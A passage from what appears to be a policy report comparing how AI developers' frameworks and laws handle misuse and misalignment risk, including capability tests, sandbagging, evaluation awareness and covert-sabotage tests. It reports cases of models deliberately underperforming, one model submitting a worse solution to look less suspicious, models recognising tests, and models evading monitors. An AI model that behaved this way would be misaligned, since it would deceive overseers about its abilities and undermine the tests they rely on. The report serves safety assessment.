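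Deployment records also help, if somebody searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after a first search missed one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic widened it to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. This is real evidence against a common tendency to do such things, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do with an opportunity it had never had.

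The objection therefore justifies wide margins of error on an estimate of propensity, but not leaving the estimate out. An assessor who leaves it out must still assume some probability of an attempt. Assuming a probability of one would be cautious, but it would rule out nearly every high-access deployment of a system capable of catastrophe.

### Capability as a predictor of misalignment

An intermediate view is that an assessor who cannot measure propensities well might still predict misalignment risk from capability, because that risk tends to rise as capability does. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons for this, each corresponding to a factor in the formula.

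More capable systems are more likely to make an attempt. As they get better at reasoning that nobody can read, they are more likely to become "egregiously" misaligned (strategically deceiving their developers and working against them) without anyone detecting it or training it out. According to the post, future gains are also likely to come increasingly from methods that encourage misalignment, such as reinforcement learning on long tasks.

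People will also give more capable systems more opportunities. Companies keep weaker systems away from high-stakes work and check their output because those systems aren't good enough to work unsupervised. Fully autonomous systems with a lot of access would be very productive, so companies will probably use them on a large scale.

Finally, an attempt is more likely to succeed. Sabotaging research undetected, escaping a developer's control and then overpowering humanity are all hard, and overpowering humanity would be hard even if the other two were easy.

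Because the factors multiply, the risk can grow much faster than any of them. If a new generation of systems doubled all three, the risk would be eight times as large. Redwood Research offers these rough figures:

| What the AI systems can do | Unmitigated risk, as a chance of AI takeover that would be equally bad |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI research and development threefold | 0.25% |
| Speed it up tenfold | About 5% |
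| Only just automate it fully, so that humans add no substantial value | 25% |

The 5% means that the risks from such systems would be about as bad as a 5% chance of AI takeover. Those risks could include lesser harms, so the figures are not forecasts of takeover. "Unmitigated" means that the company makes no specific effort against hard-to-see misalignment, though it still does things that are useful for other reasons. The figures also assume that the systems have the properties and access that the post's author thinks most likely. The author calls the figures very uncertain and quite sensitive to those details.

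With those conditions, the figures support using capability to decide when to worry, but they give less support to an assessment that doesn't distinguish misuse from misalignment. The argument doesn't imply that the risk of misuse would grow by the same factors, since less legible reasoning in a model doesn't increase the number of terrorists. Two systems at the same capability level could also differ a good deal in risk. Redwood Research expects substantially lower risk if AI systems keep writing out their reasoning in a form that people can basically follow.

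Behaviour also doesn't have to change at the same time as capability. Anthropic says in the limitations of its August assessment that propensities might change suddenly with scale, and Mowshowitz expects tipping points. A system that understands the consequences of getting caught may not attempt something until well after it becomes able to, when the attempt is likely enough to work. A capability threshold would give early warning of such a change, but a smooth extrapolation from earlier models' behaviour would miss it.

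Redwood Research expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (a chance above 5%) substantially before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. A "trustedness evaluation" tests whether a system has the abilities, such as opaque reasoning, that would make egregious misalignment plausible. A system that lacks them may be safe to use to monitor stronger ones. A system that has them might still pose little risk if its access is limited, so finding them is a reason to examine its training, behaviour and deployment. The assessor can then replace the general figures with an estimate for that system.

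## What company frameworks and laws require

Most large AI developers set their danger thresholds mainly by capability, and separate misuse from misalignment when they choose safeguards. They rarely add the two risks together. They explain these choices in safety frameworks, which are published policies on when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but a distinction that one company draws in its framework can end up in law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

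### Anthropic's change from levels to threat models

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, matched each level of capability with a set of required protections, called an AI Safety Level. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place in time. A model could need the same level because of either misuse or autonomy. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) did not justify third-level protections at the level of capability it had first considered. It turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation. A year later, Bowman and colleagues wrote that the policy's requirements had so far taken effect mainly because of the danger of serious misuse by people.

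A single security level fitted misuse and misalignment awkwardly, as an amendment from May 2025 shows. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its third-level security had to stop, and it needed two unrelated arguments to justify this. For known weapons, it feared that many people would use an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. For automated research, it feared that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which would not require stealing anything.

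Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) stopped using the levels to define future requirements in version 3.0, in February. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and preferred to say what a developer should be able to argue and which actors the argument should cover. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for each threat model, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

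The policy has four thresholds. Two concern people who want chemical or biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends partly on the role and access people give a system. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model could therefore cross it without becoming more capable, if people gave it more access.

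In February, Anthropic called this threshold "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". It has since renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" but has barely changed the definition, which still includes systems that somebody deliberately directs towards sabotage. Under this report's definitions, that would be misuse. The old name was more accurate, since an opportunity for sabotage exists whether the AI acts on its own or at someone's direction.

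The threshold for automated research is source-neutral, but the safeguards it calls for are not. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models cross it make three separate arguments:

- Users and thieves, including those backed by leading states, will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- The same is true of malicious employees with the highest levels of access, up to and including the chief executive.
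- The models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't. Its own plans at this threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by both people and AI systems.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds and separate safeguards

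OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025), tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, which describe what a system might help someone do or might do on its own. For example, a model reaches the Critical biological threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

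OpenAI considers one set of safeguards against a malicious user and another against a misaligned model that causes harm autonomously. For a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that the user cannot get the model to help, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model has good values, follows instructions, works under reliable oversight, or lacks the access it would need to do harm.

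OpenAI could also make the inability argument that the model cannot carry out the task autonomously. This works only for misalignment, because a model that cannot act alone may still be able to help a terrorist.

The requirements at the High threshold vary by area:

- For biology and chemistry, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model outside the company.
- For cybersecurity, it requires the same, and also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.
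- For self-improvement, it requires only security controls, such as limits on who can reach the model's weights.

OpenAI gives a good reason for the extra requirement in cybersecurity. A model that could break out of its sandbox or evade monitoring might weaken OpenAI's ability to track and reduce every other risk. But a model trusted with laboratory equipment might also do harm by itself, and the biological row has no matching requirement. OpenAI partly fills this gap with a separate research category, long-range autonomy, where it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for any model with High or Critical capability in a tracked area.

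OpenAI's tests mostly measure capability. The company tries to approximate everything the adversary in its threat model could extract, using a reduced-refusal model and the best available tools, and it treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound. Two other research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, also cover propensity, since OpenAI defines each as an "ability and propensity".

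In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to show how it complies with the law. It does not replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer framework's definition includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so a disaster that killed 200 people would count only under the newer framework.

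The newer document also makes loss of control a separate category, beside cyber offence, weapons and harmful manipulation. The category's three tiers still describe what a model can do. A model in the middle tier can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning. Two models with the same skills would probably fall in the same tier even if only one tended to evade oversight. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

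OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards at the High cybersecurity threshold for large-scale internal deployment, but it is not clear that a test counts as deployment. This weakness became obvious in July, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced earlier checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

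### Google's joint domain for research and misalignment

Google's first framework, published in May 2024, focused mainly on misuse. The second added an approach to deceptive alignment in February 2025, and the third still treated misalignment as exploratory in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, combines misalignment with machine-learning research in a single domain. Chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation remain separate misuse domains.

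Google's joint domain for research and misalignment has three thresholds. A model reaches the lowest when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The two higher thresholds concern AI that substantially accelerates AI development or could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. Google expects risks from misuse to increase at these two levels, along with misalignment and structural risks.

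If a model has reached no threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable because the model should lack the necessary capabilities. Once a model reaches a threshold, the criteria depend on the domain. For misuse, Google requires deployment safeguards only before external release. For research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. In this domain, Google considers the model's propensities, and at the lowest threshold it may accept the risk if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. Google gives propensity a stronger role than OpenAI does, which makes the quality of propensity tests very important.

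When Google assesses misuse risk, it also considers what other companies have released. If a similarly capable public model has few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little misuse risk. Its criteria for deployment safeguards in the joint domain don't include this factor. The difference makes sense because another company's careless release doesn't make a misaligned model inside Google safer, whereas a terrorist can switch to that company's model, so Google's safeguards against misuse may prevent less harm than they seem to.

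OpenAI's broader exception lets it relax its safeguards in any tracked area if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Doing so must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer. The first condition should rule out most relaxations for misalignment, although OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

Even Google's testing depends on whether other people might be better than its own testers at drawing out a capability. In general, Google assumes that others may put in far more effort, so it makes its tests conservative. But it does not expect anyone to work significantly harder than Google itself at automating AI research, so in that area it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence.

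### xAI's measure of dishonesty

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made a propensity part of its test for deployment. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control, it required a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a benchmark of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

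Unlike a capability threshold, this one could distinguish two equally skilled models with different dispositions, but it is still a poor measure of the risk. A model that lied in 45% of the test cases would pass, however capable it was and whatever access it had, while a weak model that lied in 55% would fail even if it couldn't escape anyone's control. In this report's formula, the rate of lying might help estimate the chance of an attempt, but it does not measure the number of opportunities or the chance of success. A low rate would not be very reassuring either if the model recognised the test.

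### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's Code of Practice separates the components of risk more clearly than any company framework. It lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as different sources of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Propensities include misalignment with human intent, and affordances include access to tools. A developer that signs the Code must therefore consider more than its model's capabilities.

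The Code requires less for thresholds. Signatories must define their risk tiers by capability and may add propensities or risk estimates. OpenAI did roughly the minimum for loss of control, since it lists misalignment as a cause of the risk but defines the tiers by capability. The Code also calls for an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk. OpenAI reports making such estimates for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, though its work on manipulation is still at an early stage.

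California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm and by how it comes about. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
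- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Expert help with weapons is mainly a misuse path, and evading control is mainly a misalignment path. The middle category, AI acting without human oversight, covers both. It would include an attack on a power grid by an agent that a gang sent out and then left alone, and the same attack by an agent that started it unprompted. This is close to Ngo's view that the two cases are nearly identical after the first step. However, if the gang directed the agent closely throughout, the attack might not count at all, because humans would be overseeing it. That exclusion seems strange, since the gang would be no less dangerous.

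SB 53 therefore doesn't sort risks by intention. It lets developers choose most of their method, but they must publish a framework and follow it. They could use one capability test for all three paths, but they would have trouble defending a framework that covered only human misuse.

### Misuse by people inside the company

Whether a company assesses misuse or misalignment matters in practice for models it has not released. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its governance document to models it has deployed externally. It also applies the document to internal models "in some cases", but only "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms".

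OpenAI's document may cover an unreleased model that disables the software monitoring it. It apparently would not cover an employee who used the same model to plan a biological attack, unless the plan also involved evading oversight. The law's wording seems broader, because it gives circumvention as one example of a risk from internal use. OpenAI may well deal with the employee through ordinary security. Its Preparedness Framework also requires protection against malicious insiders once a model reaches a Critical threshold, but it has no such rule for misuse at the High thresholds.

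Other companies handle insider misuse differently. Google monitors it but believes background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Anthropic recommends a specific argument about malicious insiders, but only at its threshold for automated research.

An incident at Anthropic suggests that this deserves more attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the company's August 2026 Risk Report, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic had first released models protected by such classifiers in May 2025. Most news coverage of the report led with the higher rating for misalignment, but The Next Web considered the missing filters more serious.

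A small group of people with an unfiltered model can add substantial risk. In the earlier example, ten million users made ten attempts a year, each with one chance in 1,000 of success, which gave 0.01 expected catastrophes a year. Suppose that a company also has 20,000 staff and contractors who are no more likely to make an attempt, but whose attempts succeed one time in ten because nothing blocks the model's answers. They would add 0.002 expected catastrophes a year, a fifth of the risk from the public, even though the group is 500 times smaller. The numbers are invented and the success rate is probably too high, but an assessor who considered only external misuse would miss this risk.

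### Estimates that nobody adds up

Of the frameworks discussed here, Anthropic's comes closest to requiring a total risk estimate, because it requires an overall assessment as well as one for each threat model. But Anthropic has expressed its ratings mainly in words, which are hard to add. If a company rates three threat models "low", and "low" means a chance of catastrophe of up to 1% a year, the total could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3%. OpenAI and Google assess the remaining risk in each area where a model reaches a threshold, but neither framework requires the company to combine the results.

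Outside review could help, but it may also be done one section at a time. Anthropic allows different reviewers to examine different sections, as long as someone reviews each one. In November METR published a review of only the automated-research section. Specialists may be the best judges of each threat model, but someone still has to check whether the overall assessment makes sense and whether the sections leave out any path that involves both people and AI.

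Anthropic must get an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, asks for one. It must also get one when a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has redacted important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, but Zinner reports that the announcement was not based on its current models, so it is unclear whether any of them counts as highly capable.

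*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate or to search systematically for unknown risks.

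Without a limit on total risk, a company cannot say how much of its acceptable risk comes from misuse and how much from misalignment, or whether the two together are too much. A company that starts from a list of known threat models may separate them carefully and still miss one. The rating came before Anthropic's version 3.0, Google's version 3.1 and OpenAI's governance document, so some scores would probably be different now, but none of these documents sets a numerical limit on the total risk from both sources.

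### Which differences are principled

The clearest principled difference is that misalignment safeguards start earlier. A member of the public cannot misuse a model before getting access to it, while a misaligned model could sabotage the company as soon as staff begin to rely on it. Companies also have good reason to examine the model's propensities when assessing misalignment and users' behaviour when assessing misuse, because that is where any harmful intent would lie. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, draws the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

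Security requirements can differ for good reasons too. Google recommends stronger protection for the weights of a model that automates AI research than for those of a model that helps people with few or moderate resources make weapons. The people who would gain most from the weapons help are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft, but a state might be able to steal the research model and use it to build much more powerful systems.

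Other differences seem to have historical causes. Companies wrote their first frameworks when chatbots were the main product and human misuse was the more immediate worry, so the thresholds for misuse are more settled, while many of those for misalignment are still exploratory. As a result, companies have better-developed rules for models that could help novices work with pathogens than for agents with administrator access. Agents now do so much of the companies' work that this history no longer justifies the gap.

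Where each framework places misalignment also seems partly accidental. Anthropic gives it a separate threshold, Google groups it with AI research, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties its firmest misalignment requirement to cybersecurity. Each arrangement has some logic, but the same model could need misalignment safeguards at one company and not at another. The different treatment of insiders is harder to defend, because the danger from an employee with an unfiltered model doesn't depend on which company employs them.

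The table shows where each framework or law separates the two sources.

| Framework or law | Thresholds | Tests | Safeguards | Total estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Separate for weapons and misalignment, shared for automated research | Capability, with behaviour and monitoring added for misalignment | Separate arguments for users, insiders and the AI | One assessment per threat model and an overall one |
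| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Shared, by area of capability | Mostly capability at full effort | Separate lists for malicious users and misaligned models | Remaining risk in each area, with no required sum |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Loss of control separate, but defined by capability | Capability, and how well safeguards work | Fitted to the model and its deployment | Probability and severity for three of four categories, with no required sum |
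| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 | Separate for misuse; misalignment joined with AI research | Capability first, then propensities in the joint domain | Separate for deployment, largely shared for security | Remaining risk at each threshold, with no required sum |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) | Answers to restricted requests for misuse, dishonesty for loss of control | Dangerous knowledge and behaviour | Refusals and filters for misuse, training in honesty for loss of control | Pass or fail on each measure |
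| EU Code of Practice | By capability, with propensities optional | Capabilities, propensities and affordances | Largely the developer's choice | Probability and severity of each systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | One scale of harm, three listed paths | The developer's choice | The developer's choice | None required |

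## Whether one set of capability tests serves both

Most developers test capability first and use the results to assess the risks of both misuse and misalignment. This works only if the two risks depend on the same abilities, and if the tests measure those abilities accurately even when a model has a reason to hide them.

### The abilities that each source needs

A person who misuses an AI system can do the steps the system can't, whereas a misaligned system acting alone has to complete every step itself or get somebody else to do it. If producing a weapon took ten steps and a model could do only one of them, but did it perfectly, the model would score 10% on a test of the whole process and couldn't produce the weapon alone. But with the model's help, a team that had mastered only the other nine steps would go from certain failure to near-certain success.

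A tester can rule out autonomous action by finding one essential step that the model can neither do nor delegate, but to rule out misuse, the tester must show that the model gives no important help at any step.

Biological misuse mostly requires advice from the AI, because the person does the physical work and provides the laboratory. Written questions about virology and laboratory methods are a sensible first test, followed by an uplift trial to see whether people can use the answers. A misaligned system with the same knowledge would still have to get the physical work done. It would need to hire or deceive people, or control laboratory equipment, for weeks without anyone asking what the work was for. A better test of this ability would give an agent a long, harmless project with simulated suppliers and staff, and record how far it got without help.

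**Cyber operations.** Tests for misuse and misalignment overlap most here, because code that exploits a flaw works whether a criminal or the model itself decided to use it. The usual test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The two risks call for different numbers of attempts, though. If a model succeeds once in twenty attempts, a criminal who can attack a hundred similar targets has a 99% chance of at least one success, while a misaligned agent whose developer shuts it down after one failure has a 5% chance. However, the agent may already be inside the network that the criminal has to break into. Testers can use one exercise for both risks if they run it twice, first with many attempts from outside the network and then with a single monitored attempt from inside.

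An insider could order a model to tamper with safety research, but the main worry is a system that does it unasked while people rely on its work. The system would have to understand the research well enough to know which small change would mislead people, and then make it without reviewers noticing. Neither virology questions nor capture-the-flag exercises measure these abilities. SHADE-Arena comes closer. It gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task, and measures how often the model completes both without a monitor noticing. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did this 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning.

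By April such tests had become central to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task on its sabotage pathways, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to retry after failing. The only inability Anthropic could still cite was that the model could not perform these tasks covertly and reliably. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, the rate of undetected success had risen from about zero in earlier models to about 3.8%.

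That average may understate the danger, because a misaligned model could wait for a good opportunity. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to try only when it was confident, it attempted just one of the side tasks and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a similar test, so the result may be a coincidence.

One set of tests can cover most of what an assessor needs to know about hacking, part of what they need to know about biology, and very little about sabotage.

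### A model with a reason to fail

An assessor who worries only about misuse can treat the model as a passive tool, with the tester playing the malicious user. If the model performs below its ability, the likely causes are a poor prompt or leftover refusals, and the tester can try to fix both.

A misaligned model might have a reason to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities, since a low score could mean fewer restrictions. This sandbagging would also make the assessment of misuse risk unreliable. If a model hid its knowledge of virology, its developer might release it without the filters it needed, and a terrorist could then use that knowledge.

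A model probably has a stronger motive to hide some abilities than others. Anthropic argues that a model disposed to sabotage has a clearer reason to hide that disposition than a model skilled at virology has to hide its skill. If so, a low score on a sabotage test deserves less trust than a low score on a virology test, even if both come from the same model.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer induces from sandbagging that a model initiates. Nearly all the experiments below study the induced kind, because researchers who hid an ability themselves know what a successful test should find. Developers might also hide an ability by accident, for example if training meant to remove dangerous knowledge only hides it.

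### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench*, a study from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test.

Their main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed family did best:

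| Developer | Scores, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The newest of these models date from early 2026, and the trend suggests that current models would do better. The measurement also depends on elicitation. Using the same fixed set of questions for every model understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08.

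These scores measure how well models can recognize an evaluation when asked directly, but not how often they try to do so unprompted or whether they act on the answer. The scores also depend on honest replies, so a model could sandbag on the test of evaluation awareness.

There is some evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of some runs, and that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are a minimum estimate of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results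 to be reliable.

How much it matters if a model recognises a test depends on what the test measures. An exam question about viruses is recognisable as a test, but that does no harm if the model still tries its best. A propensity test is meant to show what a model does when it thinks its actions have real consequences, so recognising the test can invalidate the result. The model might behave better than usual because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks a simulated action can't hurt anyone.

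The results of misuse tests can also be misleading when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed signals inside Mythos Preview related to recognising a test, then repeated its behavioural audits. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Ordinary tests had apparently made the model look slightly less willing to help malicious users than it was. Anthropic's main safeguard is evidence from monitored real work inside the company, where the model has no test to recognise, but such work includes fewer extreme situations.

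### Finding and recovering hidden ability

The most informative experiment on sandbagging is a contest that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. One of these underperformed on many tasks, and the other only on a hacking exercise. The remaining three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what.

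In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They judged one model in five correctly, and wrongly accused all three honest models. One of these was a weak public model with extra layers that did nothing. The testers had expected it to be stronger and found its failures suspicious.

In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on a single correct solution to a task and checked whether its score on similar tasks jumped. This exposed the model that sandbagged broadly and brought the testers' total to two in five. They ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercise. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised the other sandbagger's score there by about 35 percentage points. The password raised that score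 by only 13 points, so the training had evidently done more than remove the sandbagging.

Two other kinds of training did not work:

- Training on one task did not reveal what the selective sandbagger was hiding on another.
- Training the sandbaggers not to refuse harmful requests brought refusals close to zero, but their scores on other tasks mostly fell.

The second failure matters a good deal because developers rely heavily on reduced-refusal models to find dangerous capabilities, and such a model may still deliberately give a poor answer. Some earlier studies had more success with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the test.

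Access to a model's internals can also help. Niyigaba and colleagues told four open models to answer exam questions wrongly, and compared their internal activity with their activity when answering honestly. When the researchers switched off a small set of the components that differed most, every model recovered some of its lost performance. Switching off these components lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. But the researchers could make this comparison because they knew when each model was sandbagging, which an assessor with a suspicious score does not know.

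Reinforcement learning seems less dependable than training on good examples for recovering an ability that a model hides, because it can reinforce only what the model tries. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that models they had trained to underperform resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks, while training on good examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

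### How far training answers the problem

Someone who favours assessing capability alone can reasonably reply that the assessor needs to know only how well a model can do, not whether it is sandbagging. The testers in the contest often failed to identify the sandbaggers, but training on the right task recovered the full performance of both. If the training also improves an honest model, the assessor's estimate will be slightly cautious, which is a minor drawback.

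Another part of the reply is that weaker models can't sandbag well. To sandbag, a model has to recognise a test for dangerous capabilities, decide how badly to do, and make believable mistakes, preferably without writing any of this down. Anthropic used this argument for Mythos Preview, whose scores on the secret side tasks fitted the trend from earlier models. Anthropic doubted that the model could have faked such a plausible result, especially without visible reasoning.

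Both parts of the reply are convincing if the assessor can train the model, has good solutions to train it on, and is testing tasks with clear right answers, such as written biology questions, programming and capture-the-flag exercises. Developers already train models intensively on mathematics and software, which makes sandbagging there unlikely. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts are in a much weaker position, closer to that of the testers in the first phase.

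The reply is weaker for open-ended work. Nobody can write a perfect example of a new research project. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model might perform well wherever it expects people to check its answers and keep underperforming elsewhere. They caution that the models in their contest may have been easier to fix than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

It is weakest for covert sabotage. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on the secret side tasks because, it said, the obvious way of doing so would give unrealistically high scores. Training a model to get past a monitor may teach it to deceive monitors, so the result would not show what the model could do before that training. Anthropic also tested a version that refuses less often. It did no better on the side tasks, but the contest suggests that this check can miss sandbagging.

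Oddly, the older Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview on two tests of covert skills. Anthropic read the transcripts and thought sandbagging was an unlikely explanation. In a separate test of AI research ability, however, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions and deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. This happened in a single transcript, but it is sandbagging of a kind, and nobody had told the model to do it.

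Even without sandbagging, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Better prompts, tools, fewer refusals and training all raise that lower bound, but none of them establishes an upper bound. The inability argument requires an upper bound, so low scores alone are not enough to support it.

### The assumption inside a capability score

An assessor who concludes from a low score that a model lacks an ability assumes either that the model was trying or that training would have revealed the ability even if the model wasn't trying. The first assumption is about the model's propensities, even if the assessment never mentions them.

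An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on it. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that the test misses the capability 1% of the time when the model tries. The table gives the chance that the model has the capability despite failing the test, which an earlier section called q.

| Chance that a capable model sandbags | q, without training on the task | q, if training exposes nine sandbaggers in ten |
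|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 2.0% |

An assessment that ignores propensity uses the top row. If the bottom row is correct, that assessment understates q by a factor of about ten without training and about two with training.

The error in the estimated risk could be larger, because a model that hides a dangerous ability is probably more dangerous than one whose ability an ordinary test missed. Suppose a capable model would cause 0.02 expected catastrophes a year if it was honest and 0.2 if it was sandbagging. With a 10% chance of sandbagging, the true risk would be about eleven times the assessor's estimate, even after training that exposed nine out of ten sandbagging models.

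Nobody has measured how likely sandbagging is in practice, so any current estimate is a matter of judgement. For biology and hacking tests with clear answers, it is probably reasonable to assume that the model tried, as long as the developer has also trained it on the task. In February Anthropic saw unexplained modest declines on two weapons-related tests during the training of Opus 4.6, but did not believe that sandbagging had caused them. Jang and colleagues found that leading models could already reason about underperforming in training, and that the main thing they lacked was a propensity to act on that reasoning. This is reassuring about those models, but it means that their low scores could be trusted partly because they lacked that propensity.

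The assumption is large for covert sabotage, where the motive to hide the ability is clearest, the best remedy is hard to apply, and much of the safety argument depends on the result. In April Anthropic was "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests of covert skills, and less confident than it had been for earlier models. Until someone finds a way to train a model for these tests without teaching it to deceive, assessors need separate evidence that the model was trying before they can treat a low score as evidence of inability.

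## Whether the same safeguards stop both

Once a developer can no longer show that a system lacks a dangerous capability, it has to rely on safeguards. Some safeguards work against both malicious people and misaligned systems, but others work against only one, so an assessor can't credit the developer with a single level of protection without asking who is acting.

### Keeping people out and keeping a system in

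Shah and colleagues plan for the two risks differently. Against misuse, they try to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for people who try to get around the refusals, restricts the most dangerous models to vetted users, and stops thieves from copying the weights. Removing the dangerous knowledge from the model would be better still, but nobody has a dependable way to do this, and it might damage too many beneficial uses.

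One proposal for guarding against misalignment has two lines of defence. First, the developer tries to train a model that has no harmful aims. This requires people to judge the model's work well, even where the model is more capable than they are. Second, the developer assumes that this training has failed and treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

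"Access" appears on both lists but means different things. To prevent misuse, the developer controls who can use the model, while to guard against misalignment, it controls what the model can access. A company could do one very well and the other badly.

### What each safeguard does

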